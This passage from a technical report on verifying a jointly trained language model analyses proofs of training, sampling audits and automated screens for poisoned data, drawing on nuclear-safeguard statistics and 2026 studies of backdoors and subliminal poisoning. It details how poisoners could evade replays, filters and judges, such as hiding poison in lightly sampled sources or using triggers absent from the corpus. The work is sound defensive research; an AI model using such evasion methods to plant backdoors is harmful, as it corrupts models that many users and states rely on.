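The formula gives the chance of replaying a false step, but a replay might not catch it. A replay compares the sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen parameter. Training on undeclared text would normally change the optimiser state, so a replay should expose it. However, an operator could edit the parameters directly, leaving the optimiser state unchanged, and try to make an edit that the sketch can't detect. If that worked, a replay could catch the edit only if the randomly chosen parameter, one of billions, had been altered. The worst-case guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is therefore much weaker than the figures in the table. When they tried this attack on a 100-million-parameter model, the sketch still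 detected all the altered models they reported, but this is limited evidence about much larger models and better-funded attackers.

### What the members would have to trust

Liu and Sharma's most doubtful assumption is that the operator can't alter, copy or imitate the software that signs the records. This software runs on the operator's own computers, in disguised code. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. That is a reasonable first test for an academic leaderboard, the system's intended use, but a state that hosts the training site could assign a whole agency to forging records.

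The system also allows the operator only one attempt and treats an aborted run as a failure. Otherwise, the operator could keep restarting until no false step was selected for replay. Long training runs do break down for innocent reasons, so members would need to agree beforehand on how to resume one.

The verifier must have the model's initial parameters, and the guarantee does not cover what is already in them. Latam-GPT started from Llama 3.1, so a perfect record of CENIA's training would not rule out a backdoor introduced during Meta's.

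Secure hardware could replace some of this trust in the operator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals pooling patient records inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran and who supplied the data. The hospitals would get a shared model without seeing one another's records. However, these environments have repeatedly leaked secrets through side channels such as timing, and members would have to trust the chipmaker, which for most states is a foreign company.

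### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the operator prove mathematically that it had carried out an agreed computation on committed data, without revealing the data or the model. Members would not have to trust the operator's software or chips. A proof takes seconds at most to check but is extremely slow to produce.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 20-week run on the same machines would take more than 380 years. Pretraining would probably take even longer to prove, because VeriLoRA covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added parameters. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for similar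 fine-tuning, but Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for that result, so it may not be an improvement.

Proving a finished model's score on a test takes much less computation than proving how the model was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses some test text, then proves the model's score on that text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This could help members who aren't allowed to see the parameters, but the score doesn't show which documents the model was trained on.

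Sampling could also make proofs of training affordable. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the operator publish hashes of its intermediate results throughout pretraining and prove only the steps that an auditor selects. The auditor's own device would record traffic between the machines, which would make it harder to fabricate a run. The paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the arithmetic must be made exactly repeatable.

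Nobody has built the system, and its designers expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are now common among frontier models. Here too, an auditor who checks a small sample of steps will probably miss four poisoned batches. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors re-examining sampled records on computers cut off from any network, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. A joint project starting now would be wise to do the same, with a replay rate well above 1% and engineers from several members at the training site.

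### A perfect proof of a poisoned corpus

Even a flawless proof would show only that the operator trained on the documents in the manifests, in the agreed way. Like a valid signature, it would not show whether a contributor had poisoned those documents. An operator that noticed poisoned documents and quietly left them out would fail the check.

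## Random sampling audits and the chance of finding rare poison

Somebody has to read the committed documents to learn whether they are poisoned. A joint corpus is too large for people to read in full, so the members would have to rely on a *sampling audit*, in which reviewers from outside the contributing state read documents drawn at random from its delivery. The chance of finding poison this way depends mainly on how many poisoned documents there are. One reviewer would very probably find one of the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' main experiments within a week, but could expect to read for about 30 years before finding one of the 250 that produced Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

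### The detection formula

Suppose $K$ of the $N$ documents in a corpus are poisoned, and reviewers read $n$ documents drawn at random. The sampled fraction is $f = n/N$. Reviewer sensitivity, $s$, is the probability that a reviewer who reads a poisoned document recognises it as poisoned. The draw picks any given poisoned document with probability $f$, and the reviewer then recognises it with probability $s$, so the document escapes with probability $1 - fs$. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

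$$P \approx 1 - (1 - fs)^K$$

The draws are not quite independent, because each poisoned document in the sample takes up a place that another could have had. For $s = 1$, the exact result is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N-i}\right)$$

When $K$ is tiny compared with $N$, every factor is very close to $1 - f$ and the two formulas give nearly the same result. Otherwise, the short formula slightly understates the chance of a hit, which is safer than overstating it. The assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently is much harder to justify.

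Nuclear inspectors have used this calculation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, rearranges the formula in its *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) to give a sample size, $n = N(1 - \beta^{1/K})$, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing every falsified item. In one example, a plant holds 12,000 items of 20 kilograms of uranium each. Diverting 1,500 kilograms would require falsifying the records of 75 items, so inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one must check 470. The sample size depends on how much material is worth stealing, and the size of a corpus audit should likewise depend on how many documents it takes to implant a backdoor. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that using the exact formula would save the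 IAEA at most three samples.

Plant inspectors at borders use a similar formula from the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008). If the infested share is $p = K/N$ and the sample is less than 5% of the consignment, the chance of a hit is $1 - (1 - sp)^n$. For rare poison and small samples, both formulas give about $1 - e^{-fsK}$. Here $fsK$ is the expected number of hits, so a 95% chance of at least one hit requires a sample large enough to produce three on average.

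### From 600 documents to 180 million

If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and reviewers recognize every one they read, they must read a random fraction $f = 1 - 0.05^{1/250}$ of the documents, or about 1.19%, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260-billion-token corpus of Souly and colleagues' largest model would contain 260 million documents, and reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would have to read about 180 million. At three minutes per document, the smaller sample would take 97 people a year to review, and the larger one would take about 5,600 people a year.

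The members might settle for a lower chance. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors commonly plan for 20%, 50% or 90%.

| Chance of at least one hit, $K = 250$ | Fraction read, $s = 1$ | Documents, 260 billion tokens | Documents, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09% | 230,000 | 13 million |
| 50% | 0.28% | 720,000 | 42 million |
| 90% | 0.92% | 2.4 million | 138 million |
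| 95% | 1.19% | 3.1 million | 179 million |

A 20% chance of exposure might be enough to deter a government, but probably not a hacker who had broken into its archive.

Hu and colleagues' corpus of 100 billion tokens would contain about 100 million documents of average length, so their 500,000 poisoned documents would be about one in 200. Reviewers who could recognise a poisoned document would need to read 598 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take about 30 hours.

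Banerjee and Aarne warn that finding a few poisoned documents by sampling gets harder as corpora grow. If the number needed to do harm stays at 250, the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus to keep the same chance of finding one. The IPPC advises plant inspectors against checking a fixed percentage of every consignment, because the chance of detecting a given rate of infestation then changes with the consignment's size. But a fixed percentage works for a fixed number of poisoned documents. Reading a random 1.19% of a corpus of any size gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250.

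Document length also affects how many documents reviewers need to sample. If Hu and colleagues had put the same poison into documents of 1,000 tokens instead of 200, it would have filled only 100,000 documents, and reviewers would need a sample of about 3,000. Financial auditors have a similar problem with large invoices, and they sometimes draw random dollars instead of random invoices, which makes a $10,000 invoice ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. Reviewers of a corpus could draw random positions in the text and read the passage around each. With Souly and colleagues' 1,680-token documents, sampling about 1.9 million positions would give the same chance of finding poison as sampling 3.1 million documents.

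### Reviewers who miss the same thing

Reviewers who recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read need about twice the sample for the same chance of finding one. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, they would have to read 6.2 million documents instead of 3.1 million, and for Hu and colleagues' corpus, 1,197 instead of 598. If the members kept to the original 3.1 million, their chance of finding a poisoned document would fall from 95% to 78%.

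Reading more documents doesn't help much if all the reviewers miss the poison for the same reason. Suppose they would recognise every poisoned document in half of all possible poisoning schemes and none in the other half. Their average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the chance of a hit with 3.1 million documents is half of 95%, or 47.5%. Even reading the whole corpus could not raise it above 50%. If their mistakes were independent, reading the whole corpus would make a hit practically certain, because to fail they would have to miss all 250 poisoned documents.

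Reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes when the poison looks like ordinary work. One of Hu and colleagues' documents is a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentions the hostile command as an installation step. Two librarians would both have no reason to question it, but an engineer might. The members would therefore gain more from adding reviewers with different training than from adding more of the same kind.

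Auditors could estimate sensitivity, $s$, by adding harmless test documents to the reviewers' sample but not to the corpus. If reviewers find 80 out of 100, $s$ is about 0.8 for poison of that sort. The test gives little information about poison that its designers didn't think of, and overestimating $s$ makes every later calculation too optimistic.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because a thief who takes only a fifth of the material from each item, to get past a quick check, has to tamper with five times as many items. In the IAEA's example, this raises the number of falsified items from 75 to 375, and 96 precise measurements are enough to find one. A poisoner may not face this trade-off, since Hu and colleagues needed no more documents when they used inconspicuous prose than when they used obvious sample conversations.

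### Commit first, then draw

The contributor has to sign its manifest before the draw, or it could clean up the chosen documents and poison the rest. The members also need a draw that none of them can influence. Each member can pick a long random number and publish only its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the members reveal the numbers and hash them together to get a seed, $R$. Software then computes $H(R \Vert 1)$, $H(R \Vert 2)$ and so on, and converts each result into a document number between 1 and $N$, skipping repeats. Anyone can rerun the calculation. If at least one member chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, nobody could have predicted the sample.

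The last member to reveal their number can work out the seed beforehand, and might refuse to reveal it if the resulting sample would be unfavorable to them. The contributor under audit should therefore reveal first, and the members should agree on a penalty for refusing.

The contributor hands over each selected document with the hashes that connect it to the root. A document that it cannot produce has to count as a hit, because otherwise the contributor could claim to have lost exactly the documents it didn't want anyone to read. This rule may seem harsh on an archive that has to delete a ruling by court order, but closing the list of deletions before the draw would protect honest archives.

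Nuclear inspectors have tried much the same sequence. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a trial in which the operator of a uranium fuel plant declared the contents of its items before knowing whether inspectors would come to check them, and kept newly declared items available for an agreed time. The IAEA now uses such inspections at fuel plants, where operators send their declarations to an electronic "mailbox" almost as events happen. This is easier for a data contributor than for a fuel plant, because the contributor can keep a copy of every document for years without holding up production.

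Reviewers should sample the text that will go into training, after the operator's filters have run. If the filters remove half of the corpus but none of the poison, reading 1.19% of what remains takes half as much work as reading 1.19% of the full corpus and gives the same chance of finding poison. The lineage records would link each cleaned document to the contributor's original manifest.

At least two people from different members should read each document separately and record their opinions before discussing it. For some languages, the project may struggle to find even one suitable reader outside the contributing state.

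### Sampling every contributor and source

A single random sample of the whole corpus could by chance include very little from a small contributor. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the corpus into groups, called strata, and sampling a set share of each. It is natural to divide by contributor and source, so one country's scanned rulings, parliamentary records and web text would be separate strata.

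Splitting the sample this way doesn't help a poisoner who splits the poison. If $K_j$ of the poisoned documents are in stratum $j$ and reviewers read the same fraction $f$ of every stratum, the chance of missing all of them is

$$\prod_j (1 - f)^{K_j} = (1 - f)^K$$

The IAEA manual gives an example of a theft divided among three parts of a plant. The inspectors' chances of missing what was taken from each part were 45%, 14% and 81%, but their chance of missing all three was only 4.9%. The manual also models the inspection as a game in which the thief picks the hiding places that are hardest to detect, and this gives almost the same sample sizes. A joint project could therefore publish its sampling rates, as long as no one could predict which items would be drawn.

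Knowing the sampling rates helps a poisoner more when the rates differ between sources. Suppose reviewers read 2% of scanned rulings but only 0.1% of web text, because there is much more of it. The chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents is 99% among the rulings and 22% among the web pages, so a contributor that knew the rates would put the poison in the web pages. The members may still have good reasons to read more of a suspicious source, but they should also set a minimum rate for everything else.

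Drawing 1.19% of the rulings individually gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned rulings, however the contributor arranged them. To save time, reviewers might instead draw whole boxes from an archive and read everything in them. If all 250 poisoned rulings are in one box, reading 1.19% of the boxes gives only a 1.19% chance of finding any.

### What should follow a hit

Real archives contain many strange but harmless documents. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless document in 10,000, a sample of 3.1 million will produce about 310 false alarms and, with 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, about three correct detections. The IAEA usually plans its statistical tests so that the chance of a false alarm is around 1%. To meet that standard for the whole audit, the members could wrongly confirm as poisoned no more than about one harmless document in 310 million. A single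 reviewer's suspicion should therefore lead to a second examination, not an accusation.

The members should settle the procedure before drawing the first sample, while nobody knows which of them it will hurt. They need to agree on who examines a flagged document, how long the contributor has to explain its origin, whether training on the rest of the delivery stops in the meantime, and what evidence would justify removing one source or the whole delivery. If they waited until a document was flagged, the answers would depend on which state had contributed it, for example Iceland or the country hosting the computers.

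IPPC forbids inspectors to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. The same rule makes sense for audits of training data, because a poisoned delivery that has a 5% chance of passing one audit has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

A confirmed hit proves that poison is present but gives only a rough idea of how much. One hit in a 1.19% sample is compatible with a single poisoned document or with about 400. The hit also doesn't show where any other poisoned documents are, because the sample leaves almost 99% of the corpus unread.

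Sometimes the documents share something that software can search for. Hu and colleagues spread theirs over 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 styles of writing, so a search for near-copies could easily fail to connect them. But they all contained the same web address, so searching for it would have found every one. The invented rulings with the plum jam recipe are harder to search for. They all name Judge Quince, but a reviewer who has seen only one of them can't tell whether the trigger is the judge, the court, a lawyer or the date. Hu and colleagues also cite research in which the trigger never appeared explicitly in the training data.

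The members can also use the lineage records to decide where to read more documents, much as IAEA inspectors calculate an additional sample after they find a defect. After removing the suspicious documents, the members need to draw a new random sample from the rest, because their search may have found only poison that resembled the first example.

*Sequential sampling* is a less strict procedure that suits ordinary errors, since the members may have agreed to tolerate some of them. Reviewers read one batch, then accept the delivery, reject it or keep reading, according to limits set in advance. With a tolerance of 5%, they could read 100 documents, accept the delivery if at most one is corrupted, reject it if 12 or more are, and otherwise draw another batch. A delivery with exactly 5% of its documents corrupted would have about a 4% chance of being accepted after the first batch and less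 than a 1% chance of being rejected. IPPC notes that this method has no use where a single defect is unacceptable, as it would be with a backdoor.

ISO (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, offers two-stage sampling plans that allow smaller samples when earlier information justifies more trust. A joint project could reasonably use them to check scanning quality. Taking smaller samples on the basis of trust would be risky when checking for backdoors, because even a trusted member's archive can be hacked.

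### What a clean sample permits members to say

When reviewers find nothing, the formula gives an upper limit on how much poison they could plausibly have missed. Setting the chance of missing everything to 5% and solving for $K$ gives

$$K_{\max} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - fs)} \approx \frac{3}{fs}$$

Suppose perfect reviewers read a random sample of 1 million documents from a corpus of 260 million and find no poison. They can then say with 95% confidence that the corpus contains fewer than about 780 poisoned documents. This means that if there were 780 or more, a sample with no poison would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the corpus contains fewer than 780, because that also depends on how likely poisoning was in the first place.

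| Documents read without a hit, out of 260 million | Upper limit, $s = 1$ | Upper limit, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78,000 | 156,000 |
| 1 million | 780 | 1,560 |
| 3.1 million | 250 | 500 |
| 7.7 million | 100 | 200 |

An audit of 10,000 documents could rule out poisoning on Hu and colleagues' main scale, provided the reviewers could recognise it. But it would have only a 1% chance of finding any of 250 poisoned documents. A government could therefore truthfully announce that it had checked 10,000 documents and found no poison, but this would offer almost no reassurance about a simple backdoor.

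Even the strictest limit in the table isn't a safety threshold, because some backdoors might need fewer than 100 documents. If the reviewers would all have missed the poison, $s$ is zero and there is no upper limit, because the sample would look clean to them however many poisoned documents it contained.

### Reading everything with a language model

Software could read the whole corpus, which would set $f$ to 1. As round figures, a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens and a highly capable one costs $5, though prices differ between models and keep falling.

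| Corpus | Small model, $0.10 per million tokens | Capable model, $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | $26,000 | $1.3 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | $1.5 million | $75 million |

These figures include only the cost of reading. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each 1,000-token document, and writing cost five times as much per token as reading, the total would be 3.5 times as high. The most expensive case would then cost about $260 million, which a group of states might refuse to pay, while the cheapest would still cost under $100,000. Paying people $30 an hour to read the 3.1 million sampled documents would cost about $4.6 million.

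A mixed approach would be cheaper than using the capable model throughout. A small model could read all 15 trillion tokens for $1.5 million and pass the most suspicious 1% to the capable one, which would read them for another $750,000. People would then examine whatever still looked suspicious. The IAEA has similar "nested" plans, which combine two or three measurement methods and use the most precise one as little as possible. However, any poison that the small model fails to flag would never reach the capable one.

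The number of false alarms grows with the number of documents the models read. If the models together wrongly flagged one document in 10,000, people would have to examine 26,000 harmless documents from the smaller corpus and 1.5 million from the larger.

With $f = 1$, the chance of at least one hit is $1 - (1 - s)^K$. Since $f$ and $s$ are interchangeable in the formula, a model that reads everything but recognises only 1.19% of poisoned documents would have the same 95% chance of finding one of 250 as a perfect reviewer who reads 1.19% of the corpus. Recognising 1.19% seems easy for a modern model, but the 95% figure depends on the model's mistakes being independent. One model reading every document under the same instructions is likely to repeat its mistakes. If it accepts one invented ruling about Judge Quince as genuine, it will probably accept the other 249.

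## Automated screening against a contributor who knows the screen

An automated screen scores every document in a delivery, then deletes those that score badly or sends them to a person for review. Screens catch a lot of crude poison but do much worse against an *adaptive poisoner*, an attacker who knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. A contributor can often become one by running the same screen on its own computers and revising its documents until they pass.

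### What each screen looks for

*Perplexity filters* remove text to which a language model gives a very low probability. They would catch the random tokens in the gibberish experiments, but they miss fluent poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned examples for three benchmarks had a lower median perplexity than clean ones. A filter set to remove 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison on one benchmark and none on the other two. A filter for unusually predictable text would have done better there, but it could also remove statutes and court forms, which are predictable too.

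A trigger can also be a style of writing, which leaves no odd word for a filter to find. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested a defence called ONION, which deletes words that raise a text's perplexity. When the trigger was biblical style, the backdoor still worked on 93% to 99% of questions after ONION was applied, with one answer scored per question.

*Quality filters* compare a document with examples of good writing. They remove spam and garbled scans, but poisoned text written as official prose resembles those examples.

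*Word-frequency tests* flag words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a trusted reference set. Draganov and colleagues used one to catch every poisoned example in an older attack that relied on the made-up word "BadMagick", with no false alarms. Such a test might well flag Judge Quince, but it would also flag thousands of real judges, litigants and villages that appear in only one country's archives. A stricter version looks for words that nearly always occur with one label, such as "positive", but *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that this requires labelled data, which rules out raw text.

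*Clustering* uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent documents. Similar documents have similar lists. The software groups the lists and looks for a small group that stands apart, which might be rulings that break off into a plum jam recipe. Zhao and colleagues point out that clustering can fail when there are too few poisoned samples to form a group. A large archive also has many harmless small groups, such as rulings about beekeeping.

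*Spectral signatures* also use a model's internal representations of the documents, but they look for an anomalous direction, as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If $x_i$ represents document $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average and $v$ is the direction in which the documents vary most, each document's score is

$$\big((x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The filter removes the documents with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned documents share a feature strong enough to dominate the variation. In a multilingual corpus, the main direction of variation would more likely separate languages or subjects, and the highest scores could go to clean documents in a language that makes up little of the corpus.

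*Language-model judges* assess the meaning of text, so they can catch poison that statistical checks miss. Draganov and colleagues gave judges full descriptions of four older attacks, including two that hid coded messages in quiz questions. The judges caught every poisoned example and almost never flagged a clean one. But without such a description, a judge has little basis for flagging inconspicuous technical prose like Hu and colleagues' most effective documents.

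### 26,000 false alarms

Even if a screen catches all the poison in a corpus of 260 million documents, the 26,000 false alarms that come with an error rate of 0.01% would outnumber 250 poisoned documents by about 100 to one. If $s$ is the share of poisoned documents that the screen catches, $q$ is its false-positive rate, and $K$ of the $N$ documents are poisoned, then the poisoned share of everything it flags is

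$$\frac{sK}{sK + q(N-K)}$$

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents | Hours to read the clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 million | 0.002% | 650,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 million | 0.01% | 130,000 |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 0.95% | 1,300 |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 49% | 13 |

The table assumes 250 poisoned documents, a perfect catch rate and three minutes of reading per document. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one person could check all the false alarms in less than a year. Reading a random sample large enough to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned document would take 97 people a year.

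But it is hard to show that a screen is this good. A screen that raises no false alarms on 5,000 clean documents could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.06%, which would mean 156,000 false alarms in the full corpus. Many studies set their thresholds at a false-alarm rate of around 5%.

Members could also delete every flagged document without reading it. Losing 26,000 documents out of 260 million would do no harm, and nobody would have to accuse anyone. Even a 5% loss might be tolerable if it fell evenly on all members, but it would probably fall unevenly, because most screens classify old spelling and minority languages as unusual.

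Deleting poisoned documents helps only if too few remain for the attack to work. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a screen would have to catch at least 60% of 250. It would have to catch 99.5% of the roughly 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' main experiments to leave 2,500, the number at which the rare trigger barely worked.

### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues, is the most thorough test so far of whether screening can stop covert poisoning. It builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on another model's writing picks up the other model's preferences even though the text never mentions them.

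The team told a teacher model to love one of four entities (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to answer everyday requests briefly. The requests came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 fine-tuning examples. The team then deleted answers that mentioned or hinted at the entity. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity. For example, one teacher explained an API as a software intermediary.

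The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on these answers. In earlier work, subliminal learning had mostly failed between model families, but here answers written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In further tests, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 named the target as their favourite on 6% to 96% of questions, depending on the model and target, while models trained on clean answers never did.

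The 11 defences include a control that deletes 10% of the answers at random, so only ten are real attempts to find or disrupt the poison. The best-informed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, was told the target, the teacher model and exactly how the attack worked, but it flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A judge without this information flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers, but 7.8% of a clean set.

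The table gives the attack success rate in GPT-4.1 Mini after some of these defences, with one answer to each of 50 questions.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
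| Judge told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The informed judge found some real hints, such as "bin liners" in a list of party supplies from the pro-British data. But removing the answers that contained them barely weakened the attack, so the preference must also have been present in answers that looked entirely neutral.

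Paraphrasing had a larger effect. When GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer (changing "bin liners" to "trash bags", for example), the average success rate across the four targets fell from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini and from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which seems too harsh because the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24% in GPT-4.1 Mini. But the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

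The outlier detectors' failure is less informative than it looks, because every training example in the main tests was poisoned. Clustering and spectral signatures look for a minority that differs from the majority, so they had almost no chance on a dataset with no clean majority. The lack of a clean majority doesn't explain why the informed judge failed, since it could compare each answer with a description of the attack.

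Success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Clean data therefore diluted this poison, so capping each contributor's share of the post-training data would help against it. A cap would help less in a language where one state writes nearly all the example conversations. The study did not cover pretraining or test whether a preference learned in one language would spread to others.

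Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version, poisoning half of 50,000 examples. A model that favoured Reagan reworded the requests, one that favoured Catholicism answered them, and the team removed references to both. The trained models mentioned Catholicism more often when a question named Reagan than when it named jazz or robotics. The effect remained after screening by the informed judge and after paraphrasing. A keyword search would not have detected the poisoning, because the data named neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

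Post-training audits gave mixed results. When auditors put direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, to each of the poisoned models that had no trigger, a GPT-5 judge flagged something as off in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several steps, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions and a related test, in which the model completes a sentence such as "My loyalty is to", worked much less well on the backdoored models.

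### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, also hid the trigger, but in pretraining and with far less poison. They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to connect a secret prompt with a secret reply, neither of which appeared in the corpus. The poisoned text changed the model's parameters much as training on the secret itself would have. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. A member that learned the trigger and searched the whole corpus for it would find nothing.

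The team measured how often the correct next token of the reply was among the model's 20 most likely choices, which is easier than producing the whole reply. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, the figure was 100% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest, and fine-tuning on clean text did not reduce it. As with the gibberish backdoor, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its proportion of the corpus. When the team enlarged one corpus fourfold but kept about 150,000 poisoned tokens in it, the figure fell only from 25% to 20%.

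However, Winter Soldier's poisoned text is nonsense. A publicly available NVIDIA quality classifier rated every sample as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter could also remove them. They did not try to disguise the samples and left stealthier versions to later work. Phantom Transfer's poisoned text is readable, but its backdoor needed half of the fine-tuning data, whereas Winter Soldier's needs very little. Neither study shows that a small amount of readable pretraining text can implant a trigger that the text never mentions.

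The method was originally meant to let data owners prove that somebody had trained on their text. An honest contributor might use it to check that the operator had included its archive, so members should agree beforehand whether to allow this.

### Poison that extracts other members' data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a contributor who wants the finished model to reveal what others contributed. Such a contributor would worry any state that supplies confidential records. In one model, an attacker making an average of 100 attempts per topic could recover 2.4% of other people's questions almost word for word. Adding 50 poisoned examples raised that share to 8.8%.

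The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. The best detector found 39% of the poisoned examples (its recall), and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.378, where a perfect detector would score 1. It also wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3.4 million documents in a corpus of 260 million. The judge found only 4% of the poisoned examples. It checked for safety, privacy and relevance, and the poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers.

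### Results that favour screening

Other studies from 2026 are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, including the biblical-style trigger that defeated ONION. Attack success rates ranged from 50% to over 99% without a defence and fell to zero after filtering, again with one answer scored per question.

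GradSentry examines how each example would change the model. It calculates the example's gradient, a table of the small adjustments that training on it would make to the model's final layer, and measures whether those adjustments lie mainly in one direction or are spread over many. If $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_k$ are the strengths of the $k$ main directions (16 by default), the score is

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

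The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when the adjustments are evenly spread. Poisoned examples scored higher, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the examples having to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. Each example took 20 to 50 milliseconds to process. At that speed, one processor would need two to five months for 260 million examples. Many processors could share the work, but full documents would take longer than short questions.

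GradSentry would be harder to use on a joint corpus. On one dataset, WebQA, its F1 scores were 70% to 73%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean examples. It sets its threshold automatically from the gap between the clean and poisoned groups, but 250 documents in 260 million would not form a visible group. The attacks it was tested on all added the same conspicuous sentence telling the user to click a link. If a document were written in ordinary prose and the poison were all a model could learn from it, its gradient might not be spread out in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

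Hidden preferences like those in Phantom Transfer may also leave a detectable trace in the model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had one teacher with a favourite animal write datasets for ten unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model on each. The skills in these datasets vary, but the preference should change every copy in much the same way. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the parameters and $S$ measures how much the changes differ between copies, the estimated direction of the preference is

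$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ suppresses whatever varies from task to task. The team calculated the resulting direction from nine tasks and removed it from the tenth model, which lost its preference but kept its skill. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an inspector could discover the preference without knowing in advance what it was.

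If one model had written all of a state's example conversations, members could try the same method. But the method always returns some direction, which in honest data might reflect a national dialect or a polite tone. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and not on backdoors.

Other tools help once members suspect a particular behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a known preference back to the examples that caused it. In one model, training on just the 30% of examples ranked highest for a preference for dogs reproduced the full effect, but in another model, ranking whole examples was close to useless for most preferences. Masking individual tokens generally worked better than deleting whole examples.

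*ToxScreen* (2026) searches for triggers in about 800 finished models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Trying candidate strings and ranking them by attack success rate recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Members could take candidates from the corpus, such as the name of every judge. But they would need to know which behaviour to measure, and could miss a backdoor that produces one they did not think to test.

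### Testing the poison at leisure

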